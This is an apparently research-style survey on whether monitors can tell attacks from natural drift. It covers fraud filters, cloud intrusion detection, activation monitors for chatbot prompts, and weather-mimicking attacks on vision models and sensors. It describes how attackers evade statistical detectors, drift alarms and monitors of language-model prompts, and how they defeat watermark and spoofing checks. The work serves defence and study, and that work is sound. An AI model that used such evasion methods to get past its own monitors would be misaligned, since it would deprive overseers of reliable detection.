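The satellite detectors have another advantage over the grid classifiers. A spoofer usually can't remove the real signal from the air, and the real and forged signals interact to produce the distortion. An attacker who changes a grid measurement in transit replaces the true value completely, so the monitor has to find evidence of the change in other measurements or in the network traffic.

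## What works for services without physical sensors?

A fraud filter, a cloud monitor or a chatbot has even less to check its inputs against than a power grid does. No law of physics limits what a customer can buy, what a program can request from an operating system or what a person can type. Normal activity also keeps changing as new users and products arrive. Attackers can easily send test inputs, see which ones get through and adjust. Monitors for these services catch many attacks, but they often mistake unfamiliar normal activity for an attack. Other evidence, such as an account's history, can help, but it is weakest for new users.

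### Ordinary and hostile drift

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the data a model receives. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. In *virtual* drift, or covariate shift, only the inputs change, as when a sale brings in more night-time shoppers. In *real* drift, the correct answers change, as when large gift-card orders start to indicate fraud.

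Adversarial drift is concept drift that an attacker causes. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) give it three properties in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*: only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the model in use, and its purpose is to make that model fail. An operator can't easily apply this definition, because knowing that only the malicious inputs have changed requires already knowing which inputs are malicious.

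### A hidden second model

Sethi and Kantardzic's method detects attacks using informative features that the filter ignores, so attackers can't discover them by probing it. Suppose honest orders have a verified address and a normal size, and fraudulent orders have neither. If the filter uses both features, an attacker can learn by trial and error to imitate both, and the fraud then looks exactly like an honest order. If the filter uses only the address, it accepts large and normal orders alike, so probing can't reveal that size also distinguishes fraud. An attacker who has learned to imitate the address may then still place unusually large orders, and their size can expose the attack.

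The full method has four steps:

1. Rank the features by how well they separate honest from malicious inputs, and deal them alternately into two sets.
2. Train a visible model on one set and a hidden model on the other. Users see only the visible model's answers.
3. Track how often the models disagree. If the rate moves more than three standard deviations from normal, suspect an attack.
4. Have people label some recent inputs. If the visible model's accuracy has fallen significantly, retrain both models.

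Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets, including phishing pages and the mouse movements of people and bots. Their method, which uses a hidden model, detected all four attacks with labels for at most 5% of the inputs. An older method, which monitors inputs near the classifier's decision boundary, detected none of them because the simulated attacker discarded any input that might fall there. On the phishing data, average accuracy was 68.5% with the older method, 90–91% with the hidden model, and 93.8% when every answer was checked against a label.

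These experiments test detection but not attribution, because the legitimate inputs never changed. A new group of honest customers might fit the visible model's features and not the hidden model's, which would also raise the disagreement rate. They could also lower accuracy, so the fourth step would not rule them out.

Labelling the inputs on which the models disagree could help distinguish an attack from natural shift. If most of them turn out to be malicious, an attack is the more likely explanation. Focusing on these inputs also saves labelling effort. In a test on artificial data where 5% of inputs were malicious and people could label only 25, 4% of the labelled inputs were malicious when chosen at random, compared with 48% when the selection favoured disagreements. The hidden model offers less protection against an attacker who has stolen genuine customer records, because copying a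 whole record also copies the hidden features.

### Scattered and coherent false data

Korycki and Krawczyk study poisoning attacks meant to make a model adapt to false data, which they divide into two types. *Scattered false instances* are separate corrupted records, such as honest payments labelled as fraud. They can slow a model's adaptation to genuine change, but they don't form a trend of their own. A *coherent false concept* is a group of false records that resemble one another. Outlier filters will miss these records because each has plausible neighbours, and the model may adapt to them as if they were a real change.

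A new population also produces a group of unfamiliar records that resemble one another, so coherence alone doesn't identify an attack.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct recent records. It tracks the trend in its reconstruction errors across batches and signals drift when the trend in one batch no longer helps predict the next. To resist false data, it limits the influence of extreme records on its training and can ignore individual input values that look corrupted.

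The design assumes that genuine drift becomes steadily more common, whereas attacks come in bursts and make up a small share of the data. It therefore uses quantity and persistence as proxies for intent. A patient attacker with enough accounts could meet both conditions and pass as genuine drift, much like an attacker who changes inputs slowly enough to fool a moving baseline. A small group of honest newcomers might meet neither condition and be treated as an attack.

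Korycki and Krawczyk tested their detector and five standard ones on 12 data streams, most of which also contained genuine drift. They either gave 5–25% of the records wrong labels or inserted 10–100 false concepts of 250 records each. They then measured how well a classifier performed when it relied on each detector to decide when to retrain. Their detector ranked first on every stream against both types of attack. Its robustness score averaged 0.82 against wrong labels and 0.75 against false concepts. The best standard detector averaged 0.66 and 0.46, so false concepts harmed it much more than wrong labels did.

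The ranking is easier to trust than the scores, because the paper treats higher values as better even though the published formula measures lost performance. The scores also don't show how often the detector ignored a genuine change because it resembled an attack.

### Cloud monitoring when normal activity changes

*CAShift* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests for false attack alarms more directly, using data from the cloud. Its dataset records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It has 27,000 normal recordings and at least 2,000 recordings of attacks, covering 20 scenarios. It also includes three harmless kinds of change: a different application, a different version of the same application, and a different *container runtime*, the software that runs applications in isolation from one another.

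Yu and colleagues trained eight detectors on normal activity from one setup, a recent version of the website software WordPress on a common runtime. They then tested the detectors on attacks mixed with normal activity from other setups. The table compares DeepLog, which predicts the next log entry, with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which raises an alarm when it reconstructs a log poorly.

| Normal activity in the test | DeepLog, F1 | VAE, F1 | VAE alarms that were correct | Attacks the VAE caught |
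|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setup as in training | 0.95 | 0.99 | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Different application (Joomla) | 0.73 | 0.93 | 86.7% | over 99.9% |
| WordPress 4.8 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 89.1% | over 99.9% |
| WordPress 5.6 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| Different runtime (gVisor) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 50.2% | over 99.9% |

The VAE still caught attacks after the runtime change, but half its alarms were false. In a real cloud, where attacks are much rarer than in this test, the false share would be far higher. The size of the update did not reliably predict how much performance dropped. Version 5.6 is closer to the training version than 4.8 is, but the VAE performed worse on 5.6 than on 4.8, while DeepLog performed better.

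System call measurements help explain the false alarms. The share of the most affected call differed by 4.67 percentage points between normal activity and attacks. A new application or version could change a call's share by more than 3 points, and a new runtime by more than 30. A monitor that treated the largest changes as the most suspicious would therefore rank a routine runtime migration above an actual attack.

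Retraining on the new activity usually helped the VAE, provided it had enough data. After retraining on a random half of the new logs, its F1 score on gVisor rose from 0.67 to 0.94, and it scored at least 0.90 in all six changed settings. Retraining on only a tenth of the new logs lowered its score on Jinja, another new application, from 0.93 to 0.67. A simpler autoencoder scored lower on both new applications after retraining on all the new logs than without retraining.

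Training the models took one minute on a single graphics processor. Most of the work was labelling, because new logs may contain attacks and people have to label them before the model learns from them. Continued learning therefore doesn't avoid the attribution problem, since somebody must first decide which new activity is hostile.

### Chatbot monitors on unfamiliar prompts

A chatbot monitor may read the text of a prompt or the model's *activations*, the internal values the model computes while processing that text. Developers often test monitors on prompts from the same collections they used in training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, instead tested an activation monitor on each of 17 collections in turn, after training it on the other 16.

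The monitor's AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual kind of test to 0.912. Its error rates varied widely with the source of the prompts. It falsely flagged 0.4% of one set of ordinary questions and 17.4% of a set of business emails, and it missed 1.1% of the hostile prompts in one collection and 57.2% in another. Fomin also found that a simple classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy. A monitor can therefore score well by recognizing the sources of the attacks in its training data, without learning what makes a prompt an attack.

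Asking a language model to judge the prompts didn't prevent false alarms. With one version of the instructions, the model caught 93% of attacks hidden in material such as emails, but it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on real users' prompts. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts, then applied it to harmless prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot. The table shows the results for a simple activation monitor on four language models. The last two columns give the share of attacks caught after the researchers reset the threshold using real users' prompts.

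| Language model | Real users falsely flagged, curated threshold | Attacks caught, curated threshold | Attacks caught, reset to 5% false alarms | Attacks caught, reset to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

In the curated test on Llama-2, an alarm was about 19 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless prompt. Among real users, the ratio was just under 5. Resetting the threshold to 1% reduced the false alarms, but the monitor then missed 58–81% of attacks across the four models. These were published attacks that were not designed to evade the monitor, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. The language models are also small and old by current standards.

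Adapting a monitor to detect one attack can make it worse at detecting others. In another monitor, on Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the examples of harmful prompts with examples resembling an attack the monitor had almost always missed. Detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 attack types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

Long conversations create more opportunities for false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) includes harmless sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If a monitor checked each such session 1,000 times, with an independent 0.01% chance of error each time, it would falsely flag nearly 10% of them. Even so, at a setting chosen for 5% false alarms, the paper's monitor cut the estimated rate of successful attacks that went unflagged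 from 8.27% to 0.56%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tests its monitors on unfamiliar harmless traffic. The researchers tune the monitors on harmless prompts unrelated to coding, then measure false alarms on harmless coding prompts. They also use separate sets of very long harmless prompts and very long attacks, so that a monitor can't score well by treating length as a sign of an attack.

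### What can stand in for a second sensor?

A service can examine the account that sent an input as well as the input itself, but none of the available evidence is as independent of the input as a radar's readings are of a camera's.

*Account history* works like a fixed baseline. If an account has made small local payments for five years and suddenly sends its whole balance abroad, the change is informative. But criminals can take over or buy old accounts, and honest newcomers have no history. A new account is also weaker evidence of an attack when many honest users are joining. Suppose 80% of attacking accounts are new, compared with 5% of honest accounts in an ordinary week. An attacking account is then 16 times as likely to be new as an honest one. If the service opens in another country and 60% of its honest accounts are new that week, the ratio falls to about 1.3.

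*Links between accounts* can expose an attacker who reuses a device or a bank card, but families, schools and internet cafés also share devices. Several links may have one innocent cause. Fifty students in a computer room share a network, a type of device and a timetable, so those links should count as one piece of evidence.

*Network data* has similar limits. *One IP address, many users* (Cloudflare, 2025) explains that hundreds or thousands of people may now share one internet address, often because their provider has too few. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, found that these shared addresses were three times as likely as others to have their requests limited, despite similar scores for bot-like behaviour. A burst of requests from one address may therefore come from one attacker or from many people sharing it.

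*Delayed ground truth*, such as a cardholder disputing a payment weeks later, is usually the strongest evidence of the four, though it arrives too late for the first decision. A dispute may reveal that a filter wrongly approved a fraudulent payment, but when the filter wrongly blocks an honest customer, there is no payment to dispute and the error may never enter the data. An operator can estimate how often it blocks honest customers by letting through a small random sample of flagged, low-value payments and seeing how many prove fraudulent.

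### When a new population looks like an attack

Suppose a chatbot becomes available in a new language after a popular broadcaster recommends it. Thousands of new accounts appear the same evening. Many share internet addresses, and their prompts resemble one another more than they resemble existing traffic. Each of these signals would also fit a coordinated attack, and the new traffic forms the kind of coherent group that Korycki and Krawczyk warn about.

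A safety filter can flag a prompt because of its language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that text in a non-Latin script can raise a filter's "unsafe" score regardless of its content, and HaloGuard's developers built their multilingual training data to remove that shortcut. Filters can learn this kind of shortcut from attacks that use translation. For example, one of the 12 attack types that Tehabsim and colleagues tested uses translation into Zulu. A monitor could catch such prompts by treating all Zulu as suspicious, and only a test with harmless Zulu prompts would reveal that it was doing so.

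A low overall false alarm rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose speakers of the new language make up 2% of honest users, and the filter flags 20% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.89%, which meets a 1% target, yet speakers of the new language receive about 45% of the false alarms. Garland's calculation about students whose writing resembles an AI system's has the same structure. Measuring the rate separately for each language and region would reveal the difference, provided the service has enough confirmed honest users in each group.

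The blocked users suffer most of the harm. They lose access to a payment, an account or an answer, and they may have no history with the service to support an appeal. Cloudflare found the highest proportions of shared addresses in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia, so filters that rely on addresses will tend to harm people there most. The operator loses some customers, but may record them as attackers it has stopped. Retraining the filter on those records would make it more likely to block similar people.

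## Can attackers imitate natural degradation, and what exposes them?

An attacker can imitate natural degradation with a *mimicry attack*, such as a sticker that resembles raindrops on a camera lens. In experiments, imitation weather has fooled vision models, and other disguises have got past statistical detectors. Imitation often weakens an attack, but some natural conditions are so harmful that copying them barely weakens it. The defender's best response is to make a secret random change and check that the sensors respond to it, although some faults also cause sensors to fail this test.

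### Artificial fog, rain and snow

In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) trained a neural network to add fog to photographs of sunny roads. The training rewarded fog that resembled the fog in real photographs from Zurich and changed a steering model's output. On average, the fog changed the predicted steering angle by nearly 1 radian (57 degrees), although a person would steer the same way in both pictures. The researchers proposed using the images to test steering models. An attacker would need the steering model and control of the camera's data to use them.

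*fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who knows only the size of the image and adds a fixed pattern of pixels that resembles rain, snow or hail on the lens. Three small classifiers mislabelled between 30% and 82.5% of the altered images. Those figures seem to include images that the classifiers would have got wrong anyway, since the classifier with the 30% result normally mislabels about 20%. The images were only 32 pixels wide, so a single pixel represented a snowflake.

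*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) proposes printing raindrops on a translucent sticker and placing it over the camera lens. In one comparison, randomly placed drops lowered a classifier's accuracy by 3 percentage points, while drops in carefully chosen positions lowered it by 60. Most of the larger loss comes from the drops' positions, so a monitor that examined each drop separately would find nothing unusual. But the same software simulated both the "natural rain" and the attack, so the comparison doesn't show that a printed sticker would pass for rain or lower accuracy as much.

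A sticker also stays in place, whereas raindrops run down the glass and disappear when a wiper passes. A mark that remains after wiping isn't rain, though it could be a chip in the glass rather than a sticker.

### Newer imitations made with generative models

Attackers can now use image generators instead of drawing weather effects by hand. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes an attack in which a language model suggests changes to a photograph's weather, background or materials, and an image editor makes them. The attacker sees only the classifier's confidence scores and may try up to 100 images. Across eight classifiers, the attack succeeded on 78–98% of photographs, and successful attacks took 6 to 14 tries on average. The results combine all three kinds of change, so they don't show how well weather changes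 work alone.

In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that maps road edges from a car's cameras. With full access to the model, they searched for plausible shadows and wet patches that would mislead it. The model then missed 58% of the road boundaries it had detected before. Median filtering, a standard defence that smooths fine noise, restored 36% of the lost detections, compared with 81% after an ordinary pixel attack.

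The researchers also chalked rough copies of two of the patterns onto a closed road. One made the model miss a lane divider, and the other made it report a pedestrian crossing that didn't exist. The trial was small, and a driver could easily have seen the chalk.

Whether any of these imitations would pass for real weather depends on who is looking, and the tests of that are thin:

| Work | What it imitates | Who judged the realism |
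|---|---|---|
| Machiraju and Balasubramanian | Fog | A neural network, as part of the training |
| Marchisio and colleagues | Rain, snow and hail on the lens | Nobody |
| Guesmi and colleagues | Raindrops on the lens | Nobody |
| Song and colleagues | Weather, backgrounds and materials | The language model that had suggested the changes |
| Wang and colleagues | Shadows and wet roads | Two independent vision-language models |

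None of the four later papers reports asking people whether they noticed the manipulation. Marchisio and colleagues argue that nobody would notice the fake weather because there is no clean image to compare it with. That is plausible for a person glancing at a video feed, but a runtime monitor could check the shape and movement of the drops.

Wang and colleagues' test is the most informative. One of their two judges called 20.1% of attacked images and 3.5% of clean ones unrealistic, and the other called 15.6% and 1.5% unrealistic. The researchers conclude that such judges would not expose the attack. The judges would miss most attacked images, but their verdicts are still useful evidence, because a verdict of "unrealistic" was about 6 or 10 times as likely for an attacked image, depending on the judge. Both judges also accepted all 200 frames from a set of difficult real drives, so strong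 natural shadows did not seem to confuse them.

The judges saw pictures without measurements of distance or movement. Fog generated without regard to depth could still violate the fog law, and a painted shadow would not move with the sun.

### Matching natural inputs inside the model

An attack can also imitate the statistics of ordinary data without looking like weather, and researchers have defeated statistical detectors this way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed attacks that got past all ten detectors they examined. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes an attack on a detector with a reported 99% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate. The attack copies how harmless inputs behave under the detector's test.

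The *statistical indistinguishability attack* (SIA) is a general version of this idea. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, designed it to work without being tailored to a particular detector. It alters a whole batch of images together and pursues two goals:

- The classifier should give each image the wrong label that the attacker has chosen.
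- The batch as a whole should resemble a batch of natural images in the classifier's internal features.

The attack measures resemblance with MMD, the statistic behind many drift alarms. A weight sets how much the attack favours resemblance over success.

To evade detection, an attacker's batch has to match natural images at every layer of the network. When Kaya and colleagues matched only the fifth layer, a detector there flagged 3% of batches, but a detector at the fourteenth layer flagged all of them. When they matched all the layers, the detector at each layer flagged between 0% and 3% of batches of 100 images, and the attack still gave 97% of the images the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The detectors always caught standard attacks with batches of 50 images or fewer.

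The disguise also worked against detectors the attack was not designed to evade. A detector that used a trained classifier instead of MMD caught at most 6% of batches of 300. Four detectors that examine one image at a time did little better than chance, although one of them also did poorly against an ordinary attack.

Kaya and colleagues also used the method to hide natural shift. A drift detector flagged every batch of 100 images with artificial snow. After the attack altered the snowy images, the detector raised no alarm, even when given 300. An attacker could therefore exploit real bad weather while preventing the monitor from detecting it, though the experiment measured only whether the alarm was raised.

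All these results concern detection. SIA makes attacked images resemble normal ones, so when it succeeds, the monitor detects no shift whose cause it could identify. Making attacked images resemble foggy ones would test whether a monitor can tell an attack from natural fog, but Kaya and colleagues did not try that.

One detector caught 78% of batches of SIA images, with 4% false alarms, when it had 2,000 attacked images for training and testing. An attacker without access to the classifier has to develop the attack on a substitute. In one test of this, the attack's success rate fell to 46%, and the best detector caught 84% of batches of 100 images but only 19% of batches of 50. An attacker who needs to fool the system only once may never send enough images to be detected this way.

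### What imitation costs the attacker

The weight in SIA shows the price of a better disguise. Kaya and colleagues varied it and tested batches of 300 images:

| Emphasis on resemblance | Images given the chosen wrong label | Batches detected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 20% |
| Medium | 97% | 6% |
| High | 58% | 0.3% |

The medium setting lowers the attacker's success rate by 3 points and reduces the detection rate to about the false-alarm rate. Success falls sharply only if the attacker insists on near-perfect concealment.

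Carlini and Wagner measured how much more an attacker had to change an image to get past each detector. On CIFAR-10, six of the ten detectors required no extra change. The detector that required the most nearly doubled the size of the change, but the changes were small to begin with.

Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, report a much steeper cost. They studied robots that use a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera will show over the next few moments. A planner can choose actions on the basis of these predictions. The attack slightly alters the current camera image to corrupt the prediction, and a detector checks whether the prediction still looks like a natural future. Corruption is 0 if the prediction does not change. The researchers then made the attacker try to avoid the detector as well, with increasing emphasis:

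| Weight on avoiding detection | Corruption | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

Corruption fell from 0.279 to 0.064. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't avoid detection without giving up the corruption, because a corrupted prediction is inherently unnatural.

The middle rows are less reassuring. The attack reduces the detector to chance (an AUROC of 0.5) somewhere between the second and third rows, where corruption is between 0.156 and 0.241. The attacker therefore keeps 56–86% of the original effect. One of the researchers' own checks counts a prediction as untrustworthy once corruption passes 0.1, so even 0.156 is substantial by their standard.

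Beyond that point, the attacker gives up some of the corruption to look more natural than necessary. An AUROC of 0.06 means attacked predictions looked more natural than clean ones 94% of the time. A monitor that also flagged suspiciously natural predictions would catch most of the attacked ones. A sensible attacker would therefore aim for the middle of the normal range and keep more of the corruption.

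The evidence is limited to four simulated tasks, and the researchers did not test whether the disguised attacks made a robot fail. Even undisguised corruption only lowered the success rate from 97.8% to 96.6% for a robot that kept correcting its movements from new camera images. A separate undisguised attack cut success from 55% to 5% on one task with a planner that relied on its predictions.

### When natural conditions are harmful enough

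Attackers can imitate natural degradation more easily when some natural inputs already cause serious errors, because they can copy those inputs and stay within the natural range. If the model works well on all natural inputs, an attacker has to go outside that range to cause an error, which a monitor may be able to detect.

Current perception models have many such weaknesses. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) reports that in very heavy simulated fog, a model found only 7.6% of the objects it should have detected. Training a separate model for that density of fog raised the figure to 23.2%. An attacker who could produce such fog, or wait for it, would have little reason to add anything artificial.

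Wang and colleagues looked for natural failures in unaltered recordings. The mapping model missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 samples, though most of these errors were too minor to affect the car's route. The researchers then picked out the worst samples, in two groups of 50. The planned route left the road in 28% of one group and 24% of the other, compared with 52% under their attack. Choosing bad natural scenes therefore achieved about half of the attack's effect, and such images contain no manipulation for a realism test to detect.

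An attacker's main advantage is being able to choose which conditions the model meets, and where. Suppose a particular shadow pattern makes a car misread the road and occurs in one of every 10,000 places. An ordinary driver will rarely meet it. An attacker with a copy of the model can search recordings for the pattern and recreate it with a few boards beside a sharp bend, making a rare danger certain there. The shadow is real and the sensors are working, so the monitor's only clues are where and when the shadow appeared.

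This is the visual counterpart of the fault-mimicking condition for machines. If the attacker can produce the same observations as nature, watching more carefully won't help. The defender can reduce the problem by making the model more robust to natural conditions, so that the attacker can no longer exploit the most harmful ones. The defender has another option against attacks that forge a signal.

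### Testing with a secret random choice

In an *active test*, the system makes a random change that only it knows about and checks whether the sensor data change accordingly. Fog, rust and rain don't depend on the secret choice, so they affect the response only in physically possible ways. A spoofer has to produce the right response without knowing what the system chose, so it must either guess or wait for the change and react late.

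A spoofer is unlikely to guess a long random pattern. If a radar randomly transmits or stays silent in each of 20 time slots, a spoofer who has to commit in advance gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. The remaining danger is a spoofer who can react to each transmission quickly enough that guessing is unnecessary.

Active tests detect false signals, but they don't detect attacks that use real objects. A printed patch or a surface under an arranged shadow would pass because it reflects light as any other surface does.

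### Challenge and response for active sensors

An *active sensor*, such as a radar, lidar or ultrasonic sensor, sends out energy and measures what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, which randomly varies the outgoing signal and checks that the returning signal changes accordingly. This check doesn't work for passive sensors, such as thermometers, because they send out no signal to vary.

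The researchers tested PyCRA on magnetic sensors like those that measure wheel speed for antilock brakes. In their simulation of a car braking on ice, an attacker made one rear wheel seem slower than it was, and the car skidded off the road.

PyCRA allows the attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the method, but it makes three other assumptions:

- The attacker can't touch the sensor or get into its software.
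- The attacker can't tamper with the object that the sensor measures.
- The attacker's equipment takes some time to notice a change and respond.

The third assumption is the most fragile. Suppose a sensor stops transmitting at a random moment and its own signal takes 30 microseconds to fade. The monitor must ignore whatever arrives during that time, so it catches a spoofer whose equipment stops after 50 microseconds but misses one whose equipment stops after 10. The same problem arises if the sensor measures at intervals and the spoofer reacts between two measurements.

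*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed how to bypass this kind of timing-based detection and concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing of active sensors existed at that time. Shoukry and colleagues' version of PyCRA includes one countermeasure, a "confusion phase" in which the signal is weak compared with the noise, so the spoofer needs longer to recognise that the signal has changed. The sensor's own measurements are presumably also less reliable during this phase.

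A sensor can also fail the challenge without being attacked. If it transmits and nothing comes back, the transmitter may be dead, ice may cover it, or there may be nothing in range, so a missing response is weak evidence of an attack. A signal that arrives while the sensor is silent is more suspicious, because it can't be the sensor's own echo. It could still come from another car's radar, or from a broken receiver that keeps repeating its last reading.

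The timing of the unwanted signal can help separate these causes. Another car's radar doesn't follow the sensor's secret schedule, and a stuck reading never changes. A signal that stops slightly after the start of every random silence is reacting to the sensor, as a spoofer's would. Before the monitor reports an attack, it should rule out worn electronics that have become slow to settle, perhaps by testing the sensor against a known target.

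### Secret watermarks in control signals

A plant with passive sensors can run a similar test through its machinery. The controller adds a small random variation, called a *watermark*, to its commands. For example, it might make a pump run slightly faster or slower from moment to moment, in a sequence that only the controller knows. If the pump and the flow sensor are working, the flow readings will contain a faint trace of that sequence. If an attacker replays yesterday's readings, the trace of today's sequence will be missing.

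The monitor checks for the trace by correlating the watermark with the readings. The watermark must be small to avoid disturbing the process, so the correlation is weak and the test takes time. Suppose the expected correlation is 0.2 during normal operation and 0 when an attacker replaces the readings. With *n* independent samples, the measured correlation varies around the true value with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*.

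The monitor raises an alarm when the measured correlation falls below a threshold. To limit false alarms to 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations below 0.2. To detect 95% of attacks, it must be 1.64 standard deviations above 0. Both are possible when

0.2 = (2.33 + 1.64)/√*n*, so *n* = (3.97/0.2)² ≈ 394.

At 20 independent samples a second, the test takes about 20 seconds and uses a correlation threshold of about 0.083. Twenty seconds may be quick enough for a water tank, but a car at 100 km/h travels more than 500 metres in that time.

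A 1% false alarm rate is also high for a test that runs continuously. With 4,320 tests a day, the plant would get about 43 false alarms. The table shows how the requirements change the waiting time, always with 95% detection:

| Expected correlation | False alarms per test | Samples needed | Time at 20 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 394 | 20 seconds |
| 0.2 | 1 in a million | 1,024 | 51 seconds |
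| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1,577 | 79 seconds |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of 10,000 makes detection take only 2.6 times as long, while halving the watermark's trace makes it take four times as long. All these times increase if successive readings depend on one another, as they usually do in a slow process.

The main problem for attribution is that faults can also suppress the trace. If the pump jams, the flow stops following the watermark and the alarm sounds in 95% of tests. This is the same rate as under the attack, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the alarm doesn't help distinguish the two. If wear weakens the pump's response and the correlation drops to 0.1, the alarm sounds in about 37% of tests. The older detector that Taheri and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

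A second measurement can narrow the causes. If the pump's power consumption follows the watermark but the flow readings don't, the pump is responding and the fault is further along, perhaps in the pipe, the sensor or the data link. A frozen reading then suggests a broken sensor, while readings that keep changing but don't show the watermark look more like a replay.

The monitor may even be able to identify an old recording, because the recording contains the watermark that the controller was using when the attacker made it. Checking the current readings against every stretch of the previous day's watermark takes about 1.7 million comparisons, so each one needs a much stricter threshold. With a correlation of 0.2, about 1,350 samples, or a little over a minute of readings, would find a match 95% of the time while keeping the overall chance of a false match to 1%. Jams and worn parts would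 not produce a match, but a software fault that resent old data could.

Watermarks have two serious weaknesses. An attacker who can read the commands as they are sent and knows roughly how the plant responds can calculate the expected trace and add it to the false readings. Encrypting the commands makes this harder. An attacker can also keep the genuine readings and add a constant error. The trace remains, so the correlation hardly changes, and the test misses the attack just as it would miss a sensor that had drifted.

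### Authenticated satellite signals

A satellite receiver can't send the satellites a challenge, but it can check that their messages are genuine. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, offers an authentication service called OSNMA for this. The satellites use a secret key to calculate a short code, broadcast the code with their messages, and release the key only later, so that receivers can check the code. A forger would need the key before its release. Without it, guessing a 40-bit code would take about a trillion attempts on average.

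Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, report that the use of OSNMA in communication between vehicles and roadside equipment is still at a very early stage. They used an inexpensive radio transmitter to send forged ordinary civil GPS signals to a commercial vehicle unit, which accepted false journeys at up to 200 km/h without detecting the attack.

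A message that arrives intact but with the wrong authentication code is unusually clear evidence of deliberate manipulation, because the signal's error checks would normally catch damage from random noise. A missing code is much weaker evidence, since a jammer or a tunnel can also interrupt the codes. Jiménez and colleagues list geomagnetic storms, disturbances in the upper atmosphere and reflections among the natural causes of poor reception. A monitor that treated every missing code as spoofing would raise a false alarm whenever the receiver went through a long tunnel.

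A valid code doesn't guarantee a correct position, because it protects the signals' contents but not their arrival times. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them slightly later with every code intact. An accurate clock in the receiver can expose a long delay, but a very short delay is harder to detect.

The vehicle's own movement can supply another check. Bumps in the road shake the antenna in ways that a distant spoofer can't predict, and an inertial sensor in the vehicle records the same shaking. If the satellite measurements don't contain it, the signal is probably spoofed. According to the trade magazine GPS World, the check fails if the false signal keeps all the vehicle's real motion and only shifts its position, because the small movements still match. A constant error added to watermarked readings escapes detection in the same way, by leaving the genuine response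 in place.

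## How should a system act when the cause is uncertain?

Most of the cues described so far make an attack more or less likely but don't confirm it or rule it out, and the system still has to act. The right action depends on how rare attacks are, how much harm each kind of mistake would do and whether the operator can undo the action. Models that keep learning while they run need the most care, because a wrong label can keep affecting them after the incident ends.

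### How rare attacks are

Suppose a monitor checks windows of data that already look abnormal, and 1 in 1,000 of them is an attack. A cue triggers an alarm in 95% of attacks and 5% of natural shifts. In 100,000 abnormal windows, the alarm goes off for 95 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 natural shifts. Attacks therefore account for only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 999, and the cue's likelihood ratio of 19 (95% divided by 5%) raises them to 0.019. A second, independent cue with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises them to 0.19, which is a probability of 0.19/1.19, or 16%.

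| Attacks among abnormal windows | After the first cue | After both cues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 66% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 91% |

Operators rarely know the base rate, and it can change quickly. For example, if staff found a lens glued over one car's camera this morning, the last row may suit other cars on the same route better than the second row.

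Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day affecting ten records each. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson cites studies of plant operators suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

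Attacks make up a larger share of the inputs that reach attribution than of all inputs, because the monitor has already set aside the normal data. But the remaining natural cases are the ones most like attacks, so the false alarm rate is usually higher too.

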